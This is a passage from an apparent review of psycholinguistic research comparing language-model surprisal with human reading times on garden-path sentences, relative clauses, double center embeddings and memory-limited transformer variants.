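Timkey and colleagues tested this without assuming any particular curve relating surprisal to reading time. They sorted the critical words of garden-path sentences into four groups by their GPT-2 surprisal, from 12 to 20 bits. They matched each group with words from filler sentences that had surprisal in the same range and appeared at about the same position in the sentence. If surprisal determines reading time, whatever the curve, the two sets of words should take about equally long to read.

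No single curve relating surprisal to reading time fit both the fillers and the garden paths. When a word had 12 to 15 bits of surprisal and readers looked back from the following word, they took 802 ms on average to get past that following word in fillers and 1,840 ms in garden paths. A curve gives only one reading time for each level of surprisal, so one steep enough for the garden paths would predict far too long a time for the fillers. The same was true in all four groups and with the other model families, and differences in word length and frequency did not explain it.

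This is probably the strongest single result against the view that surprisal is enough to explain difficulty. It avoids the dispute about conversion rates and directly tests the prediction that equally unlikely words are equally hard. People spend more than twice as long recovering from unlikely words that overturn the structure of a sentence as from equally unlikely words that don't.

The comparison depends on GPT-2's probabilities being about right for people. If readers find the critical word of a garden path much less likely than GPT-2's probability implies, but its probabilities for the fillers are about right, the two sets of words don't really match. The result therefore rules out a curved relation as the explanation but doesn't rule out wrong probabilities. The evidence against wrong probabilities is the 34-bit calculation and the good fit in forward reading.

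### How belief updates compare

The two sets of matched words differ in how much they change the reader's idea of the sentence's structure. Syntactic belief update is meant to measure only this change. *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty* tested this measure on Huang and colleagues' reading times, adding up the slowdown over the critical word and the next two.

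In the first version of the test, Zhou and colleagues fitted the conversion rates to the garden paths and controls themselves instead of learning them from fillers, which made the test easier to pass. Every measure still underestimated the slowdowns, and only belief update put the three constructions in the right order. Surprisal predicted about the same slowdown for MV/RR, the hardest type, as for NP/S, the easiest. Supertag surprisal correctly put NP/S lowest but didn't distinguish between the other two.

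When Zhou and colleagues learned the rates from filler sentences, as the earlier studies had done, the predicted slowdowns shrank. Belief update still put the slowdowns in the right order and predicted larger ones than the other measures did, but its predictions were well below the human values. The higher-order divergences came closer to those values than the ordinary divergence did.

The correct order is encouraging but modest evidence. Three constructions can be ranked in only six ways, so a measure that ranked them at random would be right one time in six. The result also depends on how the parser represents sentences. Preliminary tests with another standard way of drawing dependency trees often gave patterns that did not match people's. Unlike surprisal, a measure of structural change has to assume a theory of sentence structure, and a researcher who can choose between theories has more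 chances to find one that matches the human data.

Belief update was also no better than the alternatives at explaining why some sentences of a given type are harder than others. Supertag surprisal generally did better, though the estimates were noisy and overlapped. Zhou and colleagues point out that two NP/Z sentences have nearly the same tree before the critical word and nearly the same tree after it, so the update is about the same size in both. The sentences differ mostly in their verbs and nouns. If one slows readers four times as much as the other, something about those words must affect how firmly readers hold the wrong structure or how easily they find the right one.

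The predicted slowdowns may be too small partly because the parser still gives some probability to wrong trees after the critical word, which would make its update too small. Zhou and colleagues therefore tried restricting the parser to the correct structure for the words read so far, in both garden-path and control sentences. With rates fitted to the garden paths, the predictions were then no longer too low for NP/S and MV/RR, but they were still too low for NP/Z.

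They describe this result as preliminary. The calculation is also odd as a model of people, because forcing the correct structure assumes that the reader finds it. The answers to Huang and colleagues' comprehension questions suggest that many readers never do. A reader who slows down by 200 ms but ends up with the wrong interpretation has not made the update that the calculation measures.

### The remaining defenses

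The best defense of surprisal theory is that no language model's predictions match a person's, so the theory could be right even if the models fail. *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* gives this defense some support, because its specially trained models show that some probabilities can produce the right slowdowns, even on new garden paths.

Whether readers have those probabilities is a separate question. Van Schijndel and Linzen recognized the risk of circularity early on. They imagined a model that recognizes each type of garden path and divides the probability of the critical word by whatever factor makes the predicted reading times match the observed ones. Such a model would fit perfectly without explaining the slowdown. They recommended choosing models on other grounds, such as how well they predict ordinary text or handle other constructions.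 Success on new sentences is better evidence than the imagined model could offer, but giving a model extra training on garden paths still means choosing it for the effect it is supposed to explain.

The more obvious ways of improving the models have not helped. Timkey and colleagues found that larger models predicted smaller garden-path effects, and that limiting a model's memory or the number of structures it tracks made little difference. They also found that taking surprisal from a model's internal layers would probably not close the gap.

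Defenders can also point out that readers' expectations vary, and a model's surprisal reflects those of an average reader at best. A person might still consider both structures possible when reading a sentence on one occasion, and have all but ruled out the correct one on another. The critical word would then be mildly surprising in some cases and enormously surprising in others, which could produce both the small forward slowdowns and the long rereading. This version of the theory seems to fit the eye movements best. But a reader who gives the correct structure a probability of one in billions has, for practical purposes, dropped it and will have to rebuild it, which makes the theory hard to distinguish from the reanalysis view.

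In some brain-imaging studies, language models accounted for nearly all of the explainable variation in people's responses to sentences, which seems to favor prediction as an explanation. Huang and colleagues reply that those studies fitted a very large number of weights to connect a model's internal vectors to the brain data, then tested the result on the same kind of text used to fit it. Even untrained networks can fit surprisingly well under these conditions. Surprisal gives one number per word and leaves only a few conversion rates to fit, so it is far less likely to fit well by accident.

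The task may matter too. People in both large studies answered a question after every sentence, which probably made them read more carefully than they would a magazine. Huang and colleagues suggest that the mismatch with surprisal may arise mainly when readers try to work out the structure in detail. A casual reader might never notice that the suspect didn't send the file, and so might never slow down to correct the misreading.

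### What the data can't show, and what would settle the question

The studies are not fully independent. Arehalli, Huang, Timkey and Zhou and their colleagues all took their garden-path sentences from the same set, which has 24 per construction and only 9 to 12 different ambiguous verbs in each. Several researchers worked on more than one of the studies. Van Schijndel and Linzen used different sentences and also found the underprediction, but with a different order of difficulty. The order that belief update predicts correctly therefore comes from only one set of materials.

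All the sentences are in English. Garden paths in other languages can involve case endings or freer word order, either of which could change how early a reader notices a mistake and how hard it is to correct. The eye-tracking estimates are also imprecise. The forward slowdown at the critical word could be from 6 to 27 ms, a range consistent with surprisal explaining all of it or half of it. Timkey and colleagues could not test individual sentences reliably, and say this would take many times more readers.

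Measuring people's expectations directly would be a good way to test the claim that the models' probabilities are wrong. Asking people to continue a sentence can measure how often they choose a particular structure, which is the quantity that matters here, though it can't measure the tiny probability of one particular word. Suppose that before the critical word of an NP/Z garden path, readers give the correct structure a probability of $p$. The control removes the other structure, so the critical word's surprisal differs between the two sentences by $-\log_2 p$, as in the earlier two-structure example. A difference of 34 bits requires $p$ to be about one in 17 billion. If even one person in 300 continued the sentence with the correct structure, the difference would be only about 8 bits, or roughly 100 ms at the generous rate of 12.4 ms per bit.

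Huang and colleagues collected continuations of this kind from 332 people and sorted them by structure, though they used them to study differences between sentences. What people write may not exactly reflect what they expect while reading. Still, this method would give an estimate of human expectations that doesn't come from a language model or from the reading times in dispute.

To settle the debate in favor of surprisal theory, a model chosen without looking at garden-path data would have to predict both the small slowdowns in forward reading and the long rereading, on new sentences and preferably in another language. It would have to predict both because a model can match either one alone by having higher or lower surprisal throughout.

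The reanalysis view fits the intermittent delays well, but so far mostly after the fact, and Paape and colleagues' model needs to be given information about which sentences are ambiguous. A complete account would predict from the words how often readers will look back and how long they will take to recover. Timkey and colleagues list several possible triggers for looking back: two incompatible interpretations may conflict, the reader may fail to retrieve an earlier word, or the reader may have stopped considering the correct structure. These triggers should produce different patterns across sentences. If readers look back because they have dropped the correct structure, they should do so more often when that structure is less expected. If they look back because retrieval fails, how often they do so should depend more on which earlier words they have to retrieve and how easily they could confuse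 those words.

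## Object relatives and center embedding: where people and models slow down

Garden paths mainly test surprisal theory against the reanalysis view. Object relatives and center embeddings also test the memory view, because it predicts the main delay at a different word than surprisal theory does. In "The driver who the kids followed", surprisal theory predicts the main delay at "the kids", and the memory view predicts it at "followed".

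Surprisal theory can explain why object relatives are harder overall, because subject relatives are much more common when both nouns are full descriptions. According to *The syntactic complexity of Russian relative clauses*, the theory does less well at explaining where in the clause readers slow down, since it predicts the slowdown at the start.

### Trouble at both words

Grodner and Gibson used self-paced reading to find which word causes the difficulty. Their object relatives had the form "The reporter who the photographer sent to the editor hoped for a story". The phrase "to the editor" separates "sent" from "hoped", so a delay on the first verb is less likely to spill over onto the second. They concluded that difficulty depends heavily on how much material separates a word from the words it links to, and that theories based only on experience don't easily explain the pattern.

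In self-paced reading, a delay at "sent" could instead be spillover from "photographer". In the subject relative, the word before "sent" is only "who". Eye tracking usually shows less spillover, and it also distinguishes a longer look at a word from a jump back to an earlier one.

Staub (2010), in *Eye movements and processing difficulty in object relative clauses*, found that the subject and verb of an object relative cause different kinds of difficulty. In sentences like "The reporter that the senator attacked admitted the error", readers were much more likely to look back from "the senator" than they were in the subject relative. They also looked back more than when the same phrase was the subject of an ordinary clause after a verb, where readers expect a subject. Leaving out "that" made them look back even more. Readers also spent more time on "attacked". Staub concludes that violated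 expectations and memory retrieval both contribute to the difficulty and affect eye movements differently. *The Matrix Verb as a Source of Comprehension Difficulty* (2016) closely replicated the finding that both the noun phrase and the verb are difficult, the noun phrase substantially more so.

Timkey and colleagues also tested object relatives in their eye-tracking study, using the same 368 readers and 409 sets of surprisal values, so their data can show how much of this difficulty surprisal explains. The table compares each word in the object relative with the same word in the subject relative. Brackets give 95% intervals for the human data.

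| Word | Measure | People | Closest model prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| the | Time on the word when the eyes then go forward | 17 ms longer (3 to 31) | 14 ms longer |
| the | Backward eye movements | 109% more (58 to 187) | 36% more |
| kids | Backward eye movements | 154% more (108 to 216) | 24% more |
| kids | Time until the eyes get past the word, after going back | 102 ms longer (23 to 180) | 37 ms longer |
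| followed | Backward eye movements | 23% fewer (2 to 42) | similar to people |

Surprisal therefore correctly predicts where readers slow down and, when they continue without looking back, about how much. It greatly underpredicts how often they look back. If readers looked back from 10% of the nouns in subject relatives, the observed 154% increase for object relatives would bring the rate to about 25%, while the predicted 24% increase would bring it to 12.4%.

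The decrease at "followed" isn't strong evidence against the memory view. A statistical model that used only word length, frequency and position predicted a similar decrease, so the decrease doesn't necessarily mean that the verb was easy. In addition, Staub's evidence for difficulty at the verb was a longer reading time, not more backward movements.

The relative clauses show the same split as the garden paths, which suggests that some readers are correcting a mistake. A reader who first takes "who" as the subject of the clause has to change that at "the kids". The correction would be easy because the mistake is only a word or two back, and rereading did add much less time here than in garden paths (102 ms, against 313 to 584 ms). But misreading "who" can't explain everything, because readers in Staub's experiments looked back even more when the sentence had no relative pronoun. Some of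 the difficulty at "the kids" might also come from having to hold it in memory alongside a similar noun.

### Reading times at the main verb

Nusbaumer and colleagues looked further along the sentence, at the main verb. They collected self-paced reading times from 475 people on 60 sets of sentences. The six sentences in each set had the same subject and main verb (bold below) but differed in what came between the two.

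| Version | Example | Words between | Time on main verb | Extra time over baseline | Extra time predicted by four models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | The violinist **leaves** the stage | 0 | 490 ms | | |
| Prepositional phrase | The violinist in the large orchestra **leaves** | 4 | 512 ms | 22 ms | −1.8 to 1.0 ms |
| Subject relative | The violinist that followed the conductor **leaves** | 4 | 539 ms | 49 ms | −2.1 to 0.0 ms |
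| Object relative | The violinist that the conductor followed **leaves** | 4 | 583 ms | 93 ms | −1.4 to 2.0 ms |
| Two subject relatives | The violinist that followed the conductor that worked in the orchestra **leaves** | 9 | 504 ms | 14 ms | −3.2 to −0.2 ms |
| Two object relatives | The violinist that the conductor that the whole orchestra admired followed **leaves** | 9 | 553 ms | 63 ms | −0.9 to 1.7 ms |

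Three of the versions put four words between the subject and its verb, yet the delays range from 22 to 93 ms, so the number of words in between can't be the only cause. Nusbaumer and colleagues conclude that linking a verb to a distant subject uses working memory, and that current models capture the predictive part of reading but not this demand on memory.

The slowdown after a single relative clause fits that conclusion, but the 44 ms gap between subject and object relatives is harder to interpret. By the counting rule of dependency locality theory, "leaves" should be equally hard in both, because the same people and events come between it and "violinist". But in the object relative, "leaves" comes right after "followed", where the memory view predicts the extra difficulty, so some or all of the 44 ms could be spillover from "followed". Grodner and Gibson avoided this problem by adding "to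 the editor".

The model predictions have weaknesses too. Nusbaumer and colleagues estimated the conversion rates from a separate collection of stories read by other people, and only four of their eleven models, none of them a GPT-2 model, showed a relation between surprisal and reading time that was reliable enough to use. The largest predicted slowdown came from a model that processes only five tokens at a time, so "violinist" is no longer in its input when it reaches "leaves". The smallest Pythia model predicted that people would read the main verb faster than the baseline in every version.

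A predicted speedup is plausible. After "The violinist", the sentence could continue with a verb, a preposition or a relative clause, but a main verb is much more likely once a relative clause is complete. A reader with perfect memory might therefore find "leaves" easier after the clause, for the same reason that extra phrases help German readers predict a final verb.

In the neural models, the surprisal of the main verb followed the human order: it was lowest with the prepositional phrase, higher with the subject relative, and highest with the object relative. But after surprisal was converted into milliseconds, the subject relative was below the prepositional phrase in all four models, probably because the conversion also uses the surprisal of the three preceding words.

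A rough calculation avoids the doubtful conversion rates. At 4 ms per bit, one of the higher published estimates for self-paced reading, a 93 ms delay would require about 23 extra bits of surprisal. That would make "leaves" around 10 million times less likely than in the baseline, which seems implausible for an ordinary verb where a verb is expected. The 22 ms delay after a prepositional phrase would require only 5.5 bits. It is therefore fairly certain that surprisal underpredicts the delay for object relatives, but much less certain for the smaller effects.

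### Fit over all words and fit at one word

A model can do well on average and still miss the difficulty a researcher cares about. Nusbaumer and colleagues measured the rank correlation between surprisal and reading time, where 1 is a perfect match in rank order and 0 is no relation. They calculated it for all the words, then for the main verb alone.

| Models | All words | Main verb, four words after its subject | Main verb, nine words after its subject |
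| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Limited to five tokens | 0.51 | 0.14 to 0.15 | about 0 |
| Neural | 0.51 to 0.53 | 0.31 to 0.39 | 0.26 to 0.41 |

Across all words, a model limited to five tokens of context seems to predict reading times as well as a transformer with 12 billion parameters. Much of the variation in reading time comes from word length and frequency, and any model that has learned which words are common can predict some of it. At the main verb, the five-token models fail because the subject is outside their context. Surprisal from the neural models still helped to predict reading times there after controlling for length and frequency. Adding the number of words between subject and verb improved the predictions further, so surprisal did not capture the whole effect of distance.

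The drop in correlation from about 0.52 to 0.35 exaggerates the neural models' failure. Main verbs differ less in length, frequency and surprisal than words in general, and correlations tend to shrink when the range is narrower. There are also far fewer main verbs. A better comparison would show how well one half of the readers predicts the other half at the same verb, as Huang and colleagues did for garden paths. Without that figure, the contrast between neural and five-token models at the main verb is more informative than the drop.

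Still, the distinction matters for any claim that a model reads like a person. Studies of ordinary text, including most of the evidence for surprisal theory, measure how well a model fits human reading across all words. A model can do well on this measure and still get every object relative wrong, because object relatives are too rare to affect the average much.

### Faster reading after two embedded clauses

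People read the main verb faster after two relative clauses than after one, by 35 ms for subject relatives and 30 ms for object relatives. No model predicted this. Distance-based memory theories don't predict it either, because a second clause puts more people and events between the subject, "violinist", and the main verb, "leaves".

Nusbaumer and colleagues suggest that readers adapt within the sentence, so that processing one relative clause makes the next one easier, but they treat this as an open question. By their own statistical threshold, the differences between one clause and two were negligible. The safest conclusion is that a second clause added no measurable difficulty at the main verb, not that it made reading easier.

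The two subject relatives may not really test nesting. "That worked in the orchestra" comes at the end of the first relative clause and interrupts nothing inside it, so only one clause separates a subject from its verb. The two object relatives are a true double center embedding, so the lack of extra difficulty there is much more surprising.

Readers may have stopped trying to understand the sentences with two relative clauses. Each participant read 20 of these sentences, none with a comprehension question, and anyone who noticed this could press the button steadily to the end. The medians fit this explanation. The median time on the main verb was 438 ms after two object relatives, almost the same as after a prepositional phrase (435 ms) and well below the 467 ms after one object relative. The average after two object relatives was much higher, at 553 ms, because some reading times were very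 long. Perhaps a minority of readers worked hard on the sentence while most moved on. Position may matter as well, since people often speed up as a self-paced sentence goes on, and the main verb is the third word of the baseline but the twelfth word of the double embeddings.

### When a missing verb goes unnoticed

Better evidence about double embeddings comes from sentences that lack a verb. Compare these:

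- The flat that the cleaner who the agency had hired was tidying on Friday looked lovely.
- The flat that the cleaner who the agency had hired looked lovely.

The shorter sentence is ungrammatical because "the cleaner" has no verb, but many English speakers don't notice when a verb is missing in this way. Lyn Frazier discussed a similar pair in 1985 and credited the observation to Janet Fodor. In 1999 Edward Gibson and James Thomas published ratings in which people judged such sentences no worse than the complete ones. Morten Christiansen and Maryellen MacDonald later found that people rated them better than the complete ones.

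Gibson and Thomas attributed the illusion to forgetting. At "the agency", the reader is expecting three verbs. The middle one takes the most memory to keep track of, so the reader forgets it. A sentence with two verbs then seems complete, and the third verb in the grammatical sentence is unexpected.

Vasishth, Suckow and colleagues (2009) tested this with reading times in *Short-term forgetting in sentence comprehension*. Their English sentences included "The carpenter who the craftsman that the peasant carried hurt supervised the apprentice", with and without "hurt". Readers were faster just after "supervised" when "hurt" was missing, even when other words separated the verbs. In an eye-tracking version, people spent less time rereading when the verb was missing, but their first looks at the words showed no difference.

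German readers showed the opposite pattern, slowing down when the middle verb was missing from German sentences of the same kind, in both self-paced reading and eye tracking. To test whether they were just counting the commas that German requires around relative clauses, Vasishth and colleagues added commas to the English sentences, and the illusion remained. They suggest that German speakers are better at keeping expected verbs in mind because German subordinate clauses end in a verb, which gives them constant practice in waiting for one.

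Frank, Trompenaars and Vasishth (2016), in *Cross-Linguistic Differences in Processing Double-Embedded Relative Clauses*, tested that suggestion with people who read English as a second language. Dutch subordinate clauses end in a verb, as German ones do, but Dutch doesn't require the commas that German does. Dutch speakers reading Dutch slowed down when a verb was missing, as Germans do in German, though the evidence was weaker. If German and Dutch speakers had trained their memories to wait for verbs, they should be able to use that skill in English. But in English both groups showed the illusion, reading the word after the last verb more slowly when all three verbs were there.

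This is good evidence that a fixed limit on memory can't be the whole cause. Frank and colleagues argue that readers learn the patterns of each language separately. Three verbs in a row are common enough in Dutch and German but very rare in English, so readers don't expect the third English verb even when the grammar requires it. The illusion was stronger in the Dutch group, who were students of English and averaged 28 out of 30 on an English test, compared with 20 for the Germans. More experience with English therefore seems to strengthen the illusion, which makes it unlikely that the illusion arose only because reading a foreign language overloaded their memory.

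The samples were small, with 24 Dutch speakers tested in Dutch and 22 others tested in English. The Dutch sentences also used subject relatives, which are generally easier than the object relatives used in the English ones. Frank and colleagues reply that the memory load is the same because each verb has the same number of nouns to link to in both languages.

They also compared the reading times with surprisal from a recurrent network trained on more than 10 million Dutch and English sentences. On the word after the last verb, the network's surprisal in Dutch was 3.49 bits with all three verbs and 4.40 bits with one missing. In English, it was 2.46 bits with all three and 2.15 bits with one missing. Leaving out a verb therefore raised surprisal in Dutch and lowered it in English, the same reversal that people show, although a single network with the same memory processed both languages.

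The network's effect is in the right direction but far too small. At 4 ms per bit, the English difference of 0.31 bits would add about 1 ms, while the Dutch speakers took roughly 27% longer on that word in the grammatical sentences, judging by the coefficient that Frank and colleagues report. The human delay is probably also spillover from the previous verb, where the network showed no reliable difference. The network's results show that the statistics of a language can reverse the effect, but not that they account for its strength in people.

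### Forgetting the words that are easy to guess

Memory and experience could also work together, as in lossy-context surprisal, where readers predict each word from an imperfect memory of the earlier ones. Futrell lists the differences between languages in structural forgetting among the patterns this theory explains. In this account, a reader who has forgotten part of the sentence fills the gap with whatever is usual in that language.

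Hahn and colleagues tested a detailed version in *A resource-rational model of human processing of recursive linguistic structure*, using sentences like these:

- The report was surprising.
- The report that the doctor annoyed the patient was surprising.
- The report that the doctor who the diplomat mistrusted annoyed the patient was surprising.

Someone who forgets an easily guessed word such as "that" in the second sentence might reconstruct the opening as "The report by the doctor annoyed the patient". This is already a complete sentence, so "was" is unexpected. Replacing "report" with "fact" should help, since "that" follows "fact" about 70% of the time but follows "report" only 0.7% of the time. Replacing "annoyed" with "cured" should also help, because reports don't cure patients.

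A reader with perfect memory would get no such help, because the sentence still needs a verb after either "The fact that the doctor annoyed the patient" or "The report that the doctor annoyed the patient". So surprisal from ordinary GPT-2 predicted that the noun would have no effect at "was" in the nested sentences. Dependency locality theory predicted that deeper nesting would be harder, but it also predicted no effect of the noun.

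Hahn and colleagues measured reading with the Maze task, in which people choose each next word from two options. The table shows how much longer people took to choose the last verb, with 95% intervals.

| Change to the sentence | First experiment (100 people) | Second experiment (200 people) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two embedded clauses instead of one | 217 ms (144 to 297) | 337 ms (267 to 411) |
| "Fact" instead of "report", with an embedded clause | −166 ms (−297 to −41) | −105 ms (−194 to −18) |
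| "Fact" instead of "report", with no embedded clause | 297 ms (34 to 566) | 193 ms (37 to 357) |
| "Annoyed" instead of "cured" | not tested | 96 ms (36 to 156) |

The noun "fact" made the verb harder to read when there was no embedded clause, because readers expected "that" instead, but easier when there was one, presumably because readers could recover the "that" they had partly forgotten. Hahn and colleagues' model predicted both effects. It uses GPT-2 for the statistics of English but retains on average only 10 of the previous 20 words. It learned the chance of keeping each word from Wikipedia, not from reading times.

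Simpler kinds of forgetting did worse. If the model lost every word with equal probability, it predicted the effect of the noun but not that of depth. If it kept only the most recent words, it predicted the effect of depth but not that of the noun. But the model has one adjustable number, the average number of words it keeps, and it predicts the human pattern only when that number is between about 4 and 17. At higher values it behaves like ordinary surprisal, and at lower values it can't distinguish one embedded clause from two.

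People also leave out verbs when they write. When completing an opening such as "The report that the doctor who the diplomat", some participants used too few verbs, more often after nouns like "report" than after nouns like "fact". The same was true in Spanish and German. German speakers can evidently lose track of a verb too, at least in sentences nested this deeply, so they may differ from English speakers only in degree.

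The delay Hahn and colleagues found for two embedded clauses contradicts Nusbaumer and colleagues' finding that a second clause added nothing. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. Readers have to decide which word fits to get through the Maze task, whereas in self-paced reading they can press the button without understanding the sentence. Hahn and colleagues also showed each person only ten of the critical sentences, to limit adaptation. Their result therefore seems a better guide to whether double embeddings are hard, and the faster reading in Nusbaumer and colleagues' study may reflect readers' effort more than the difficulty of the sentences.

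### Telling memory from experience

A longer distance between two words strains memory but can also help prediction, so lengthening it doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. *Dependency Resolution Difficulty Increases with Distance in Persian Separable Complex Predicates* lists studies in English, German, Chinese, Russian and Hindi in which readers slowed down when the distance was longer, and others in some of the same languages in which they sped up.

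Language models let researchers hold memory constant. If a model with access to every earlier word reproduces a human effect at full size, exposure to text is enough to produce the effect, although human memory may have shaped that text. A model's failure to reproduce an effect is easier to interpret, provided the model predicts the relevant structures well. GPT-2, for example, fails to predict the "fact" and "report" effect, which a reader with perfect memory would have no reason to show.

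Researchers can also give people practice with object relatives. If the memory view is right, this should reduce the difficulty at "the kids" but leave most of the difficulty at "followed". If experience is the only cause, it should reduce both. The practice would have to be extensive. Frank and colleagues found no sign that the missing-verb illusion weakened as participants read more double embeddings, but each person read only a handful.

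Studying differences between readers would help too. Nusbaumer and colleagues gave every participant a working-memory test but have not yet made full use of the scores. They found that at the main verb, surprisal from neural models correlated less with the reading times of fast readers (0.15 to 0.22) than with those of other readers (0.36 to 0.40). People with better working memory tended to be faster and more accurate, but they may also have more reading experience, which a study would have to measure separately.

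Hahn and colleagues' sentences would suit such a study particularly well. In their model, the noun stops helping as memory improves, because a reader who remembers "that" doesn't need to reconstruct it. So among people with similar reading experience, those with better memories should show a smaller difference between "fact" and "report" in nested sentences. If the difference is the same for everyone, imperfect memory probably doesn't cause it.

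## Whether smaller or more forgetful models are closer to people

One popular explanation for the shortfalls described in earlier sections is that language models predict text too well. If a model easily predicts a word that a person would not, its surprisal for that word will be too low. If so, making models worse at prediction, by giving them less knowledge or a poorer memory, should bring them closer to people.

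Until about 2022, studies kept finding that the better a model predicted text, the better its surprisal fitted human reading times. Then, in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, Oh and Schuler (2022) found the opposite in 17 models from three families, with 124 million to 66 billion parameters. They measured fit by how much surprisal improved a statistical prediction of reading times that already used simpler properties such as word length. In every family, the smallest model fitted best and fit worsened as model size increased, both for self-paced reading of stories and for eye movements on newspaper editorials. Shain and colleagues' finding that their two largest models fitted worse than the small GPT-2 follows the same pattern.

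How well a model predicts human reading times depends on how much it has been trained as well as on its size. Oh (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, found that most models' predictions were best after about two billion tokens of training and then got worse. For comparison, the Pythia models are trained on about 300 billion tokens.

### What large models know about rare words

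Oh, Yue and Schuler (2024), in *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size*, sorted the words in four reading-time datasets into fifths by frequency. In all four, increasing model size worsened predictions of reading times most for the rarest words. Larger models gave these words much lower surprisal than smaller models did, so the predicted reading times were too short.

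Snapshots of the Pythia models during training show when this difference appears. At 1,000 training steps, or about 2.1 billion tokens, surprisal depended little on model size. From 2,000 steps on, the larger models kept getting better at predicting rare words while improvement in the smaller ones slowed, and the errors in predicted reading time grew fastest for the larger models.

Oh and Schuler had already noticed that large models underpredict reading times for names and overpredict them for function words such as conjunctions. Underpredicting the names probably leads to overpredicting the function words. Suppose function words take readers an extra 16 ms and rare names an extra 48 ms. A small model that gives them 4 and 12 bits of surprisal fits both at 4 ms per bit. If a large model gives them 4 and 8 bits, no single rate fits both. A compromise of 5 ms per bit predicts 20 ms for the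 function words, which is too long, and 40 ms for the names, which is too short.

Oh and colleagues also tested how the larger models predict rare words so well by hiding all but the last 49, 24 or 9 tokens of the text. Surprisal rose for every model, but more for the larger ones, so some of their advantage comes from using words much further back. The larger models had also learned stronger associations between nearby words.

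### The argument for less superhuman models

In *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, Oh and Linzen (2025) argue that models exceed people in two kinds of memory. The first is long-term memory for training text. A typical English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by age 12, while Llama 3 trained on up to 15 trillion tokens, roughly 150,000 times as many. Such a model can predict "Tupelo" after "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", which many readers could not do. Training a model on some biology and physics textbooks improves its fit to readers who know those subjects, but training it on too many makes the fit worse.

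The second is short-term memory for the text so far. When a passage repeats, a transformer can give the repeated words a probability close to one. People predict these words less accurately, and their reading speeds up less than it would if they remembered the passage word for word. Thamma and Heilbron describe a 2023 study by Vaidya and colleagues in which making GPT-2's attention fade with distance reduced this difference.

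Oh and Linzen extend the argument to hard sentences. They suggest that models have little trouble with nested clauses because models can retrieve many earlier words at once, and little trouble with garden-path sentences because models can keep several possible structures available. They call the existing evidence observational and preliminary, since most of it comes from studies of ordinary text that did not vary what readers knew or had to remember.

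Knowledge of rare words can't explain much of the garden-path gap, because a garden path and its control share the same critical word. For garden paths, the argument therefore depends mainly on short-term memory and on how many sentence structures a model can keep track of at once.

### Cutting off the earlier words

The simplest way to weaken a model's memory is to delete most of the text before the word it has to predict. *Context Limitations Make Neural Language Models More Human-Like* did this with trained models. The table shows how well their surprisal fitted the eye movements of people reading English newspaper text. The scores are improvements in log-likelihood per word, multiplied by 1,000, and higher scores mean a better fit.

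| Model | Parameters | Whole sentence so far | Only the previous word |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small recurrent network | 27 million | 7.4 | 7.5 |
| GPT-2 small | 117 million | 6.9 | 7.6 |
| GPT-2 medium | 345 million | 5.8 | 6.7 |
| GPT-2 large | 774 million | 5.9 | 7.5 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.6 billion | 5.6 | 7.4 |

Deleting context helped the larger models most, but it only raised GPT-2 XL to the score that the small recurrent network already had with the whole sentence. In Japanese, all three models tested, including the smallest, improved when given only the previous word.

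Yet people remember more than one word, so the improvement may have little to do with memory. Reading times depend partly on how common a word is and on which words usually appear next to each other. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) notes that adding the frequencies of single words and word pairs improves predictions of reading times more when the surprisal comes from a better model. Surprisal from powerful models evidently leaves out some of this information, and deleting the context may just restore it.

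### Making attention fade

A gentler method keeps all the words but gives the distant ones less weight. In 2024 Andrea de Varda and Marco Marelli added a bonus for recent tokens to the attention scores of a trained GPT-2 and reported a better fit to reading times. Clark, Oh and Schuler (2024), in *Linear Recency Bias During Training Improves Transformers' Fit to Reading Times*, give their formula for the new score of a token $d$ steps back:

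$$0.37\,e^{-82.86\,d} + 0.63 \times \text{original score}$$

With these settings, the current token ($d = 0$) gets a bonus of 0.37, and the token before it gets about $10^{-36}$, effectively zero. The formula therefore slightly favors the current token and, by shrinking all the original scores, spreads attention more evenly over the rest, which is not much like gradual forgetting. De Varda and Marelli also chose the settings that best fitted a set of reading times. Clark and colleagues did not generally reproduce the improvement with a different model and six sets of reading data.

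Clark and colleagues had more success with ALiBi, a method designed to help transformers handle longer texts. For a token $d$ steps back, ALiBi subtracts $m \times d$ from the attention score, which multiplies the token's weight by $e^{-md}$ before the weights are rescaled to add up to one. Each attention head, a separate unit that looks up earlier words, has its own value of $m$. For a token ten steps back, the head with $m = 1/4$ multiplies the weight by 0.08, while the head with $m = 1/256$ multiplies it by 0.96. Adding ALiBi to a trained model made the fit worse, but training the model with ALiBi from the start improved the log-likelihood by over 400 points, summed over about 730,000 reading times. Using different values of $m$ seems to matter, perhaps because it lets different heads specialize in different grammatical links, in which case the improvement isn't simply due to forgetting.

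Thamma and Heilbron (2025), in *Human-like Fleeting Memory Improves Language Learning but Impairs Reading Time Prediction*, got the opposite result with a form of forgetting closer to theories of human memory. Their models kept the last ten tokens perfectly, but attention to older tokens faded along a fixed curve. They paired each forgetful model with a perfect-memory model that had the same starting weights and saw the training text in the same order, and repeated this ten times. Forgetting slightly improved next-word prediction and raised scores on a grammar test by 1.0 percentage point after training on 10 million words and by 2.3 points after 100 million. But the fit to self-paced reading times fell by 176 and 98 log-likelihood points, and the fit to eye movements by 17 and 18.

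These models learned from no more text than a child hears, so too much training text can't explain why better predictors fit reading times worse. Memorizing rare words doesn't seem to explain it either. The fit got worse mainly on rare words. If the models knew those words too well, their predicted reading times would be too short, but that wasn't why the fit got worse.

### Forgetting that depends on the words in between

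Bu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static and Linear*, compared several restrictions under the same conditions. They trained models with two or four layers on three text collections of 10 million to 2 billion tokens, and tested them on six English reading datasets. Besides ALiBi and short windows, they tried two mechanisms in which forgetting depends on the content of the words in between. In one, the model learns a retention value between 0 and 1 for every word, and the weight of an earlier word is multiplied by the retention values of the words after it. Before rescaling, values of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 would reduce the weight to 41% of what it would have been, while three values of 0.99 would reduce it only to 97%.

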